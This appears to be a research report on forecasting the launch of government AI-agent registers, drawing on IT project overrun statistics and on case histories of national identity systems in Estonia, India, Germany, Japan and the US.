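A badly chosen list of past projects gives a misleading forecast, however careful the calculation. People who name comparable identity systems from memory tend to name the ones that work, because they can still see them in use. In the invented example, their list would include only the four systems that launched, and an agent register would seem certain to arrive within eight years. This is selection bias, which occurs when the way cases are chosen is related to how they turned out.

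Recent programmes bias the list in a less obvious way. A list of systems launched by the end of 2026 includes a programme decided on in 2023 only if it took about three years or less. Slower programmes from the same year are missing, so the list makes governments seem to be getting faster.

Bias can also enter after the data are collected. Flyvbjerg and colleagues criticise the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, for removing 56 of 542 projects from a study because their overruns were larger than any in a second, smaller dataset. The institute assumed that the 68% of projects without data on early costs had no early overruns, and acknowledged that its figures might therefore be too low.

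The remedy is to set the rule for which programmes to include before looking up their results, and to base it on a government's decision to commit to a programme rather than on the programme's launch. The list then includes every programme of a given type that a government committed to in a given period, whatever the outcome.

### A narrow class or a broad one

Even a forecaster who follows an honest rule for choosing past projects must decide how similar they should be to the new one. Cantarelli and colleagues note that a broad class of past projects mixes unlike cases, while a narrow one contains too few to be reliable. They cite a study of 52 projects in which matching on more features made forecasts more accurate, but left fewer projects in each class and made the results less reliable.

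The choice of past projects can change the forecast greatly. According to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), an IT project needs 58% added to its schedule for an 80% chance of finishing on time, based on 1,318 projects worldwide, but 140% based on the 36 British ones. A system promised in 24 months would therefore get 38 months using the worldwide projects and 58 using the British ones. The British projects look more relevant to a British ministry, but the 140% figure depends on the seven or so slowest of them.

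The same document treats a class of fewer than 20 projects as too small. It uses statistical tests to decide when to combine classes, which works well for large samples but can mislead for small ones. The six British bridges and tunnels in the data overran by 60% on average, compared with 28% for all 117 worldwide, but the test found no significant difference (p = 0.09). With only six cases, a test will often miss a real difference.

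A forecaster doesn't have to rely entirely on one reference class. One approach in the Cranfield review gives more weight to the cases most like the new project. Another starts from the reference class and adjusts the forecast as evidence about the project comes in. If neither is practical, forecasting from both classes at least shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

Agent registers are an extreme case of this problem. No register of AI agents has been finished, so the narrowest class is empty. Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants have the same difficulty, because nobody has built one. Cantarelli and colleagues report a proposal to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity instead. For agent registers, the nearest equivalents are identity schemes and registers of other things, such as drones and companies.

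## How far government IT projects overrun

An agent register is a government IT project, and researchers have cost and schedule data on thousands of those. Most of them have little in common with an agent register, but the sample is large enough to show how often projects go badly wrong, which a dozen identity schemes are too few to show.

### The typical project and the expensive minority

The best-known data come from *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011), which reported that 1,471 IT projects ran over budget by 27% on average. One in six ran over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%. Those projects alone add 33 points to the overall average, so the rest must have come in slightly under budget on average, and very few projects had an overrun close to 27%.

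*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covers 1,355 public-sector projects, drawn from freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments, from audit reports and from agencies' own documents. On average, the projects had a budget of $130 million and lasted 35 months. The typical project kept to its budget and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% of projects went more than 25% over budget, compared with the fewer than 1% expected under a normal distribution. Half of these outliers overspent by more than 130%, and their median delay was 41%. Outliers made up 21% of e-government projects and 41% of data management projects, and an agent register has elements of both.

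The figures of 0% and 24% for a "typical" project cover only the 31% of projects whose final cost fell between 30% under and 25% over budget. Another 51% lost much of their funding, 75% on average, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg have no schedule figure for these "starved" projects. Some of them presumably delivered a smaller system, and some delivered very little. A government that promised a system in 24 months could expect it after about 30 months if the project stayed near its budget, and after about 34 if it became an outlier.

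*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from US federal agencies and half from companies. The ratio of actual to estimated cost could be calculated for 4,677 projects, and it had a median of 1.0 and a mean of 1.8. Public projects had the same median but a mean of 2.1, against 1.4 in the private sector. In the worst case, a small workflow customisation budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000, about 280 times the plan. Overruns did not get better or worse over the 13 years.

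Underruns were about as common as overruns. In the dispute over what causes overruns, Flyvbjerg's case for biased planners rested on construction projects, 86% of which cost more than planned. IT estimates show no similar tendency to be too low, although budget cuts may hide one by pushing final costs below the estimate. The main danger in IT is the small share of projects that overrun by an enormous amount.

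### How a power law works

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the expensive end of their data follows a power law, which is a curve with a fat tail. It has two parameters. The tail starts at a ratio x₀, and the exponent α sets how quickly larger ratios become rare. A smaller α means a fatter tail. For any ratio x above x₀, the density is

f(x) = ((α − 1) / x₀) × (x / x₀)^−α

To find the chance that a project in the tail exceeds a given ratio x, one adds up the density from x to infinity. With u standing for the ratio divided by x₀, this is the integral of (α − 1)u^−α from x/x₀ upwards, which comes to

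P(ratio > x) = (x / x₀)^−(α − 1)

For costs, the best fit had x₀ = 2.0 and α = 2.3, so the power in the formula is −1.3. Under this fit, among projects that cost more than twice their budget, 2^−1.3, or 41%, cost more than four times the budget, and 5^−1.3, or 12%, cost more than ten times. The data above ten times lie higher than the curve, so 12% is probably too low. The researchers tested a lognormal curve, the usual alternative, and rejected it because it did not fit the data.

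This tail probably holds about 10.6% of projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put 26.5% of "the observations" there, or 495 projects, but 495 is 10.6% of the full sample of 4,677. It is 26.5% of about 1,870, which is 40% of the sample and so probably the number of projects that went over budget at all. The earlier public-sector figures support this reading. Half of the 18% in that study, or 9% of all projects, cost more than 2.3 times their budget. The curve puts 8.8% of projects above that level if the tail holds 10.6% of them, and 22% if it holds 26.5%. About one IT project in nine or ten therefore costs more than double its estimate.

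In data like these, the largest overrun grows with the number of projects sampled. On the fitted curve, a sample with ten times as many projects should have a largest overrun about six times as big. Small samples will therefore usually understate the risk of the class of projects they come from.

### From late to very late

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had planned and actual durations for 962 projects. The tail of the schedule overruns starts at 1.08 times the planned duration, almost as soon as a project is late, and has an exponent of 3.3. The chance that a project in the tail takes more than x times its planned duration is (x/1.08)^−2.3, which gives 47% for 1.5 times the plan and 24% for twice the plan. The schedule tail is thinner than the cost tail.

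To turn these into chances for any project, a forecaster needs the share of projects in the schedule tail. The researchers do not give it, but other figures allow two rough estimates. The British uplift for IT projects worldwide, 58% for an 80% chance of finishing on time, implies that 20% of projects take more than 1.58 times their planned duration. On the curve, 42% of tail projects take that long, so the tail would hold about 48% of all projects. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's figures imply a median delay of at least 24% among projects with schedule data. On the curve, 73% of tail projects exceed that delay, so the tail would hold at least 69%.

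| Time taken | For a 24-month plan | Chance within the tail | Chance for any project, if the tail holds 48% | Chance for any project, if the tail holds 69% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.5 times the plan | Over 36 months | 47% | 23% | 32% |
| Over 2 times | Over 48 months | 24% | 12% | 17% |
| Over 3 times | Over 72 months | 10% | 5% | 7% |

The formula also applies to projects that are already late. Of those that pass 1.5 times their planned duration, (2/1.5)^−2.3, or 52%, go on to pass double. The median late project finishes at about 1.35 times the duration it has already reached. A system planned for 24 months and still unfinished at month 36 therefore has an even chance of running past month 49, assuming it is finished at all. The remaining wait grows as time passes, whereas on a bell curve it would shrink.

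The evidence for the schedule curve is weaker than for the cost curve. The researchers' test shows only that the 962 durations are compatible with a power law. They also cite Little's study of 106 software projects at one company, which took twice as long as estimated on average and whose overruns fit a lognormal curve. Using a lognormal curve here would mostly lower the chance of extreme overruns. The rows for 1.5 and 2 times the plan depend less on the choice of curve.

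### Why one problem can spread

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by the same team, compares IT with 22 other types of project and concludes that IT has the fattest tail of cost overruns. The figures here come from Percival, who writes a newsletter on change in government. Of 5,360 IT projects, 41% went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games in the data. Some 18% of the IT projects went over by more than half, a middling share among the project types. But these overran by 453% on average, more than the worst projects of any other type. They alone add 82 percentage points to the average IT overrun, about as much as the entire 80% mean overrun in the 2022 data.

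The tail parameter for IT was 0.92, and every other project type had one above 1. It is far below the 2.3 from 2022 partly because the convention differs. The 2025 parameter is the power in the chance formula, so the comparable 2022 figure is 1.3. At 1.3, 41% of the projects beyond any given ratio go on to double it, and at 0.92, 53% do. Below 1, the mean of the curve is infinite, so the average overrun keeps climbing as researchers add projects. Real overspending has a limit because sponsors run out of money or patience, but forecasters should still distrust any average cost overrun for IT, including the 1.8 above.

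Flyvbjerg and colleagues trace the fat tail to the links between a system's components. They compare it to lightning striking one clump of trees, where the size of the fire depends on how many clumps touch. The components of an IT system depend on one another, often in ways nobody planned, so a fault in one can force changes in another.

They tested the idea on a simulated project with 300 components, each with a planned cost of one unit. About half had no links, while one had links to 75 others and another to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran by a random amount, up to 280 units, and the same overrun spread to every component linked to it, then to the components linked to those, and so on. The total costs followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 for real projects.

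The simulation shows that such chains could produce a fat tail, but it is weak evidence that they do. Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose to include the two highly linked components and took the limit of 280 from the worst project in their data. The simulated tail also starts at 28.7 times the budget, whereas the real one starts at 2.0 times. A simulated project can reach that point only if at least 30 components overrun, so the model explains disasters better than it explains projects that cost two or three times their estimate. They acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on real systems.

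If this effect does operate, it threatens the general use of an agent code more than its launch. A launch only has to connect the register of codes, the register of mandates, and one service such as the tax board. General use needs many agencies and banks to read the same mandates, and a late change to the format would force each of them to alter its software. Estonia plans to test one complete process in one service first, which would keep the number of connected systems small.

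### Denmark and Norway

Overruns have been smaller in Denmark. *Government IT Projects* (2022), a study of 54 Danish government projects that finished between 2011 and 2020, reports cost and schedule overruns well below those in earlier research. *Cost and schedule overrun in Government IT projects* (2020) had already found the same for 48 Danish projects. The projects still finished late on average.

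The Danish sample has an advantage over Flyvbjerg and colleagues' because, since 2011, Danish ministries have had to report on every IT project with a budget of at least DKK 10 million (about $1.6 million). Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for data and 29 agreed, and firms that track their projects well were probably more willing. According to *Spotlight on the Positives* by Alami, Østergaard Madsen and Krancher, the 54 Danish projects ranged from 52% under budget to 169% over, and 23 finished under budget.

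Small samples tend to miss the extremes, but luck is probably not the whole explanation for such a mild worst case. If Danish projects followed the 2022 power-law cost curve, about 7% of them would run more than 169% over budget, and there would be about a 2% chance that none of the 54 did. The Danish record is therefore probably better than the general one. But 54 projects are too few to show that Denmark is free of disasters, since even if the curve applied in full, there would be about an even chance that none of them had a tenfold overrun.

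*Government IT Projects* credits four practices: building one team from the ministry and its suppliers, accommodating uncertainty, managing the project rigorously, and using people who already know the field. The evidence comes from interviews and documents. For *Spotlight on the Positives*, the researchers spoke to 15 people from 12 projects. In 11 of the 12, the project team, the suppliers and the affected departments collaborated in some form, though in some projects the supplier stayed at arm's length. One project manager had the supplier's staff sit beside the ministry's so that they could ask each other questions. All 12 projects came in under budget, but projects that overspent may have worked in the same way, and people who finish under budget are likely to credit their own methods.

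Cutting the scope also helped. Three of the 12 projects dropped or postponed part of the system, including the two with the largest underspends, 44% and 37%. A ministry can meet its date and budget by delivering a smaller system than it promised. Estonia has already cut the scope of its agent code. The October draft left out companies and allowed each person only one agent.

*PROGRAM DENMARK* (Svejvig, 2025) compares Danish and Norwegian government projects, using figures marked as draft. Large projects are those above DKK 200 million in Denmark or NOK 300 million in Norway. Since 2011, Denmark has required its ministries to follow a standard project model with outside risk reviews.

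| Projects | Number | Mean cost overrun | Median cost overrun | Mean delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, large, without the model | 8 | 110% | 84% | 25 months | 18 months |
| Denmark, large, with the model | 6 | 80% | 26% | 31 months | 28 months |
| Denmark, smaller, with the model | 62 (30 for delay) | 12% | 2% | 4 months | 2 months |
| Norway, large | 13 | 2% | −3% | 29 months | 14 months |

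In the second row, one outlier ran 402% over budget and accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points in the average. The other five projects overran by about 16% on average.

Norway's row matters most for forecasting launch dates. Its finance ministry requires two outside reviews of large projects and asks for two budgets, one with a 50% chance of being enough and one with an 85% chance. Norwegian projects kept to their budgets but ran as late as Danish ones, by 29 months on average and in one case by 105. These figures are rough because they cover only 13 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues assume that cost and schedule overruns occur together, but in Norway they did not. Good control of IT spending is therefore little evidence that a government will launch on time.

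### Size and duration

The smaller Danish projects cost about €5 million on average and typically finished two months late. That is encouraging for Estonia, since the €1 million for Reason Reserve would fall below even the Danish reporting threshold, though it pays for only part of the work on agents. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues split their projects into three equal groups by size and found no significant difference between the cost tails (p = 0.863). The two results may be compatible. Half of the Flyvbjerg projects had budgets below $0.7 million, so the largest third probably mixes projects of a few million dollars with very large ones. The Danish comparison separates these, but it has only 14 large projects.

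Studies conflict more directly on whether longer projects have larger cost overruns. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to a project's average cost risk. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, which draws on more than 5,400 projects studied with Oxford, reports that each extra year increases cost overruns by 15% and that longer projects are also more likely to run late. The 2022 study, however, found no significant difference in cost overruns between short, medium and long projects (p = 0.933).

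Much of this difference probably comes from the use of averages. In fat-tailed data, a few long projects with huge overruns can make the average overrun rise steeply with each added year, even if most long projects do no worse than short ones. The projects in the 2012 study were also far larger, with an average budget of $130 million against about $9 million for public projects in the later one. The later finding deserves more weight for a project as small as an agent code, but it covers only costs. The only evidence on whether longer plans slip further is a brief remark by McKinsey, so a forecaster has no good reason to add extra delay for a long plan.

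### What the ratios leave out

Cancelled projects are missing from most of these figures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated projects because organisations seldom record their final costs, and they note that including these projects would make the results worse. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe a cancelled project that began in May 1996, when Britain's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters awarded a £1 billion contract to change how 17 million people collected their benefits at 20,000 post offices. Problems appeared by July, and before the end of the year the planned software development had grown from seven months to twelve. The sponsors abandoned the project in May 1999 with the software unfinished and the expected launch three years late. The chances in the schedule table apply only to completed projects, so they don't account for cancellations like this one.

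Programmes still under way are missing too, and audits can partly fill that gap. *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the Department of Defense's 24 major business IT programmes. In the roughly two years from January 2023, officials at 12 of them reported cost increases, with a median of $173.5 million. Seven programmes (29%) reported delays of 3 to 48 months, with a median of 15. Only 11 of the 24 were still developing new software. If all seven delays fell among those, the share delayed would be 64%.

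Costs and dates also don't show whether a system was worth building. McKinsey found that large IT projects delivered 56% less value than predicted. A register could open on time and still be of little use if banks and agencies never checked it.

The overrun figures leave out delay before a project has a firm plan, which is their most serious omission for estimating when governments will set up agent registers. Flyvbjerg and colleagues took their cost estimates from the final business case, which a government writes long after it first commits to a project. *The decision-making phase in government IT projects* (2020), by Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, measured this earlier period for 96 projects and found that ministries took 17 months on average to go from deciding to start a project to beginning development. In that time they revised the budget and schedule of most projects,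 usually to higher costs and later dates. Preparation was shorter when a ministry built the system itself, used agile methods or bought through an existing framework agreement instead of a full EU tender.

An overrun measured from the revised plan leaves out all of this. If the supplier of the invented identity programme had promised to launch within 12 months of signing its contract, the 15 months it took would have made it 25% late. That is almost exactly the typical delay Budzier and Flyvbjerg report, yet the programme took more than twice as long as the government first promised.

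## National identity systems from decision to general use

National identity systems make the years before a final business case easier to see, because governments publish the dates of laws and first cards.

The table gives dates for five systems that governments launched and kept. Estonia's ID card holds the keys for signing in to services and making legally binding digital signatures. India's Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that a service can check against a person's details, fingerprints or irises in a central database. Germany's identity card has a chip with an online function that the holder activates with a PIN. Japan's My Number Card is a chip card that carries a national number. REAL ID is a US federal standard for driver's licences and identity cards, which the states issue and federal agencies check at places such as airports.

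| System | Decision | Law | Promised launch | Launch | General use | Spending against budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia: ID card and digital signature | February 1999 at the latest | February 1999 (cards), March 2000 (signatures) | Unclear | 31 January 2002 | Late 2004 | No comparable figure |
| India: Aadhaar | 28 January 2009 | 26 March 2016 | Unclear | 29 September 2010 | Mid-2014 | ₹128.7 billion against ₹129.8 billion, to March 2021 |
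| Germany: electronic identity card | March 2005 | June 2009 | Unclear | 1 November 2010 | Not reached by 2025 | No comparable figure |
| Japan: My Number Card | June 2011 | May 2013 | January 2015 | January 2016 | October 2022 | No comparable figure |
| United States: REAL ID | May 2005 | May 2005 | May 2008 | 2012 | Between spring 2022 and early 2023 | No comparable figure |

Several of these dates depend on a judgement about which event counts as the decision. *Electronic identity management in Estonia between market and state governance* (Martens, 2010) dates the idea for Estonia's card to 1997, but the first firm commitment was the act of February 1999. India's government approved a unique ID in March 2006, but only for poor families. In January 2009 it created an authority to issue ID numbers to all residents.

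Launch dates are also open to argument. Gunter (2002) reported in *First Estonian ID cards issued* that about 200 prominent Estonians received cards on 28 January 2002, while ordinary applicants had to wait until 31 January. The card worked as an identity document immediately, but holders could not sign documents with it until free software came out in October. For Aadhaar, the table gives the date the first number was issued, but residents may have had to wait longer for a service that accepted it.

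Estonia's date for general use, when half of the people had enrolled, is an estimate. The country issued 117,609 cards in 2002, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's anniversary article *The ID-card turned 20 years old*. Pedak's *eID Estonian experience* (2013) reports that it issued the millionth in October 2006, when 90% of people aged 15 to 74 had a card. If enrollment grew steadily between those dates, half of the age group would have had cards by late 2004. For Germany, a person counts as enrolled only after setting the ID card's PIN, because the card's online function does not work without it.

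### Passing the law

Germany took 68 months to go from decision to launch and spent 51 of them on legislation. The cabinet adopted its plan for electronic cards in March 2005, and the identity card act followed in June 2009. Preparing the card offices and producing the cards took the remaining 17 months.

Japan's national identity number system started a year late because of a delay in parliament. The government's June 2011 outline promised that people would start using the numbers in January 2015. The prime minister dissolved the lower house in November 2012 before it had passed the bill, and the next government had to introduce a new one. Parliament passed it in May 2013, and the first cards came out in January 2016. The schedule ratio is 54 actual months divided by the 42 first planned, or 1.29.

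Estonia needed two acts, one for identity documents and one that gave digital signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones. The debate over the ID card was as much about its purpose as about privacy. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, an Estonian witness recalled that members of the constitutional committee asked what services the government would offer with the card, and that the government found this hard to answer.

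India began issuing Aadhaar identity numbers before parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016. The government had created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) by executive order, and by the end of that month UIDAI had issued 999 million numbers, according to *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), a state audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India.

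Launching without a statute let Aadhaar start quickly, but it left the scheme's legality unsettled until much of the country depended on the number. Opponents had been challenging the scheme in court since 2010. In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one and let the state require Aadhaar for welfare payments and tax. It also struck down the rules that tied the number to bank accounts and mobile phones, along with the section that let private companies use the number to verify identity. The next year Parliament amended the act to let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again with the customer's consent.

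Forecasters cannot predict when an identity system will launch from the date of its law. Germany's system launched 17 months after its law and Japan's about 32 months after, while India's launched five and a half years before its law.

### Writing the standard and buying the system

The REAL ID law gave states three years to comply but came without a usable standard. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish the detailed regulations until 29 January 2008, according to the Transportation Security Administration's rule *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025). That left states less than four months to change their licensing systems, retrain staff and start checking documents in a new way. The original deadline was therefore unachievable, through no fault of the states.

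India overlapped these stages. In June 2010, three months before issuing its first number, UIDAI invited companies to express interest in running its technology. It requested full bids in January 2011 and signed a seven-year contract with HCL Infosystems in August 2012. By March 2012, it had already issued about 160 million numbers. Waiting for the final contract would have delayed the launch by about two years.

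The harder technical problem was to make sure that nobody received two numbers. For each applicant, UIDAI first compares names and other details with its records, then compares fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled. The work therefore grows much faster than the population. A billion people make about 500 quadrillion pairs to compare (a billion times a billion, divided by two). Three companies supply the matching software, and when one system finds a duplicate, another checks the finding. People review the disputed cases.

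Estonia did not have to build a population register for its identity card, because every resident had received a personal code in 1992. The card only had to prove its holder's link to an existing entry. Estonia also had a fixed deadline, since the first Estonian passports, issued from 1992, lasted ten years and a large share of the population would need new documents in 2002 whether or not the card was ready. Estonia's planned agent code would start from the same population register, so there would be no need to establish who the principals are.

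The state hired the Swiss company Trüb to make the cards and the Certification Centre, a private firm owned by two banks and two telecoms companies, to issue the digital certificates. The government was responsible for the signing software but did little, according to Martens, who worked at the Certification Centre and so had a stake in the account. The firm and its owners wrote the software instead. The four owners split the cost equally, according to SK ID Solutions (2003), the same firm under its later name.

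Budgets are hard to compare because costs are spread in this way. American states paid for much of REAL ID, and Estonian banks and phone companies paid for part of the card. India's record is the clearest. Up to March 2021, UIDAI spent ₹128.7 billion, or about ₹100 (a little over one US dollar) for each of the 1.29 billion numbers. Its yearly budgets for the period add up to ₹129.8 billion, but these are revised budgets, updated during the year, so comparing spending with them doesn't show any overrun against the original plan. They also leave out what other agencies spent.

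### Enrolling people: Aadhaar and REAL ID

India's UIDAI issued 298 million numbers in the year to March 2014, or about 25 million a month. At that rate, it would have matched the 162 million REAL ID cards that American states had issued by January 2024 in less than seven months. India has about four times as many people as the United States, but that explains only part of the difference.

The two governments paid for enrolment differently. UIDAI works through registrars, such as state governments and banks, which can hire agencies to collect the data. By 2021 there were 177 registrars and 436 agencies. UIDAI pays them for each number they generate (₹100 since 2019), so enrolment centre operators earn more when they enrol more people. In the United States, Congress left the states to pay most of the cost. States worried about reissuing millions of cards without federal money, according to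 Biometric Update's *Twenty years later, the REAL ID debate refuses to go away*.

Applicants also had different reasons to sign up. Aadhaar gave many poor Indians their first widely accepted proof of identity, and the government required it for more and more benefits, such as subsidised food and guaranteed work. An American with an ordinary driver's licence gained nothing from a REAL ID until airports stopped accepting the old licence, and the government kept postponing that change.

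About half of the states at first resisted REAL ID over cost, privacy and extra paperwork, according to WBHM public radio's *Twenty years later, the REAL ID deadline is here*. States began to comply in 2012, and some federal buildings started to require compliant cards in 2014, according to One Mile at Time's *The REAL ID Deadline Is Here, 17 Years Late*. Some states banned compliance by law. In October 2016 the Department of Homeland Security refused five states more time. Idaho had dropped its ban that year, and Oklahoma followed in 2017 and Missouri in 2018. This chronology comes from the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns against REAL ID and regrets the reversals, so it has no reason to exaggerate how well the pressure worked.

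The deadline for travellers nevertheless moved from October 2020 to October 2021, then to May 2023 and May 2025, according to Fox News' *Real ID deadline nears, lawmakers warn of privacy concerns*. Pandemic backlogs at licensing offices caused some of the delay. But TSA believed the repeated extensions had also led people to expect another one, so they felt no urgency to get a card.

People usually upgrade to a Real ID when their licence expires, every three to eight years (Vock, 2024, *TSA proposes softer rollout of Real ID enforcement*). If every renewal after 2012 had produced a compliant card, nearly all drivers would have had one by 2020. But in January 2024, 110 million people held newer cards marked as non-compliant, and another 14 million had old cards with no marking. In 22 states, fewer than 40% of cards met the standard.

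Extrapolating back from TSA's figures, REAL ID passed half of all cards in spring 2022 or early 2023, depending on how one reads the growth rate. TSA put coverage at 56% in January 2024 and growth at "0.56 percent per month", and forecast 61.2% for May 2025. The earlier date assumes that the number of compliant cards grew by 0.56% a month, and the later one that coverage rose by 0.56 percentage points a month. Only the first reading fits the forecast, since 56 × 1.0056¹⁶ is 61.2, while the second would give 65%.

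Enforcement at airports began on 7 May 2025, 17 years after the first deadline. The Department of Homeland Security then put compliance among travellers at 81%, according to the law firm Miller Mayer. This figure is not comparable with the 61.2% forecast, which covered all licence holders, including people who never fly. Enforcement did not mean that airports turned away travellers without a compliant card, but TSA (2025) warned them to expect extra screening and possible delays. Other federal agencies may phase in their own checks until May 2027.

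India's fast enrolment reduced the quality of its identity records. By November 2019 UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 numbers because the holder already had one. That is under 0.05% of the total, but it includes only the duplicates that were found. More seriously, in 2018–19 about 73% of the 30 million updates to fingerprints and other biometrics came from residents who paid to correct faulty records. UIDAI had also given numbers to about 115 million children under five without taking their biometrics, so it could not confirm that each child had only one number. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India criticised all of this. A register of AI agents enrolled as quickly would probably contain similar errors, which would take years to correct after launch.

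### Persuading banks and agencies to accept the credential

Estonia enrolled people quickly, but hardly anyone used the ID card electronically in its first five years. Estonians could already sign in easily through their banks, which had offered online banking since 1996 and let other services, including the tax board, use the same login. A customer typed a one-time code from a printed card and needed no extra equipment, whereas the ID card needed a card reader and software. Around 2009, bank codes still accounted for an estimated 80% of online authentication, according to Martens.

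People moved gradually to the state's credential for several reasons. The banks agreed with the telecoms companies and the government to promote it, and later announced that they would phase out the code cards. The national health system did not accept bank logins because it needed stronger security. Online voting also brought in new users, as up to 40% of those who voted online in 2007 had never used the card electronically before. Pedak dates the sharp rise in e-services from the millionth card in 2006, which suggests that service providers waited until enough people held the credential before building around it.

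By early 2012, at least half of all Estonian card holders had signed something digitally, according to RIA's *eID card a ten-year success*. Half of the population had the card by late 2004, so active use may have lagged ownership by up to seven years. Estonians now authenticate themselves nearly 500 million times a year, by Ilves's count, and much of that happens on phones. In 2022 the physical card had only 200,000 active electronic users, out of 1.49 million cards in use. Newer credentials have partly replaced the card, but the personal code and the services built on it remain in use.

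India attracted relying parties to Aadhaar by charging them nothing. In March 2017 the government allowed phone companies to re-verify all their customers through Aadhaar, and that October it ordered banks to link accounts to it. Between September 2016 and March 2019, UIDAI handled about 6.4 billion e-KYC checks, which send a customer's verified details to a company. Banks and phone companies made 94% of these checks. UIDAI began charging ₹20 a check only in March 2019. At that price, the earlier checks would have cost about ₹127 billion, almost as much as UIDAI spent on the entire programme up to 2021.

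The Comptroller and Auditor General of India objected that free checks for companies broke UIDAI's own rules and lost revenue. UIDAI answered that charging would have stifled good governance. Companies would certainly have made fewer checks at full price, so the lost revenue is smaller than ₹127 billion. The free service probably sped up adoption a great deal, because a phone company could replace a slow paper process at no cost. Aadhaar's usage figures are therefore weak evidence of what companies would have paid for.

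### Holding without using: Germany and Japan

Germans must have an identity card or a passport, so the new card spread as old ones expired, but few people used its online function. Only 9% had ever done so in 2021, according to a slide deck by Initiative D21, a partnership of business and government that surveys Germans each year. The share reached 22% in 2024 and 25% in 2025, nearly 15 years after launch. In Initiative D21's *eGovernment MONITOR* (2025), 42% had set the PIN needed to use the function. That share rose by nine points from 2023 to 2024 but by only three the next year. At three points a year, it would reach half in about 2028.

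Even these figures may be slightly too high, because Initiative D21 has surveyed people online, which leaves out those who do not use the internet. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Digital Identity in Practice* (2025) found that 35% of German-speaking adults had activated the function in October 2024, a few months after Initiative D21 reported 39%.

Germans are willing to deal with the state online. Of those who had to file an income tax return in the previous three years, 85% had done so at least partly online. Since only a quarter of identity card holders have ever used the card's online function, most of those taxpayers must have proved their identity another way. Of the people surveyed, 51% said that having to identify themselves digitally was a reason they didn't use online government services more.

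Initiative D21's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Digitalen Identitätengesetzes*, a comment on a draft law for the European identity wallet, attributes the low use of Germany's electronic identity card to a lack of applications, not to technical defects. A speaker at a Bundestag hearing (2026) similarly credited part of the recent rise in use to private companies that accept the card for opening bank accounts and activating phone contracts, where it replaces a slow video call. *The path dependency of national electronic identities* (Kubicek and Noack, 2010) compared Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain and found that differences in technical design did not influence how far the systems spread or how much people used them.

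Japan's identity card is voluntary, and few people got one at first. In 2020 the government began giving people who got a card points to spend in shops. In 2022 it raised the offer to 20,000 yen (about $150) for people who got a card, registered it as their health insurance certificate and linked a bank account for public payments. The share of residents with a card rose from about 45% in June 2022 to about two-thirds in March 2023. It passed half in October 2022, six years and nine months after the card's launch.

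The government also applied pressure during the campaign, announcing in October 2022 that it would stop issuing the old health insurance certificates, which it did in December 2024. Because the payments and the announcement overlapped, nobody can say how much of the rise each caused. Growth was much slower after the payments ended. The total reached about 80% of the population by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *Four in five Japanese now have national IDs* (2026), so the last 13 points took almost three years.

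The card now has more everyday uses than Germany's. UN ESCAP's *Japan's My Number Card Adoption Tops 100 Million* (2026) says it serves as a legal health insurance certificate, which most people need several times a year, and people can also open bank accounts with it. Biometric Update's *Japan opens My Number Card to private app integration by Toshiba* lists the financial sector, the online retailer Rakuten, Japan Post and the phone company NTT Docomo among the businesses that use it to verify customers. But the 80% figure, which came from the minister in charge of the programme, counts cards issued. It doesn't measure how many holders have used the chip, a number that was embarrassingly low in Germany.

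### Compulsion, a single register and an everyday use

Making a credential mandatory reliably gets it into people's hands. Every Estonian citizen over 15 must hold the card, and e-Governance Academy quotes an official of the Police and Border Guard Board, which issues it, who credits this rule with solving remote authentication years before other countries did. Finland introduced an electronic card in 1999, before Estonia, but the card was voluntary, and Finnish banks also offered logins that other services accepted. The Finnish card ended up with less than 1% of online authentications.

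Estonia's compulsory card nearly failed for lack of use in its first five years, so compulsion did not create use. But because the card was compulsory, almost everyone already had one when the banks and the health system changed their policy. Germany made the wrong part compulsory. People had to hold the card, but the online function was optional, and millions never switched it on.

A single national register mainly saves time before launch. Estonia had one for a decade before it introduced its card, and India built one as it enrolled people. The United States has no such register, and each state keeps its own licensing records, so the federal government had to negotiate with more than 50 authorities and could move only as fast as the reluctant ones. A register does less to increase adoption, since Germany's low use of its digital ID is not caused by missing records.

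People who hold a national ID are most likely to start using it if they need it often. Estonians sign in to a bank far more often than they file a tax return, and Indian welfare recipients must prove their identity every time they collect food rations. A person who needs a credential once a year is likely to forget the PIN, which is a problem for an agent code that works only at government services. Residents would probably use the code more if banks accepted it too. One way to involve banks is to let them own part of the system, as with Estonia's Certification Centre.

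These effects are hard to separate because the systems that did well had several advantages at once. Estonia had a compulsory ID, a register, participating banks and a small population. India had a central authority, payments per enrolment and welfare benefits that depended on the ID number. No country in the table changed only one of these factors.

### The medians and how little they support

The table below shows the number of months between the dates given earlier. For Estonia, India and the United States, the time to general use is an estimate.

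| System | Decision to launch | Launch to general use |
|---|---|---|
| India | 20 months | About 45 months |
| Estonia | 35 months | About 34 months |
| Japan | 54 months | 81 months |
| Germany | 68 months | More than 170 months, not yet reached |
| United States | About 85 months | About 120 months |
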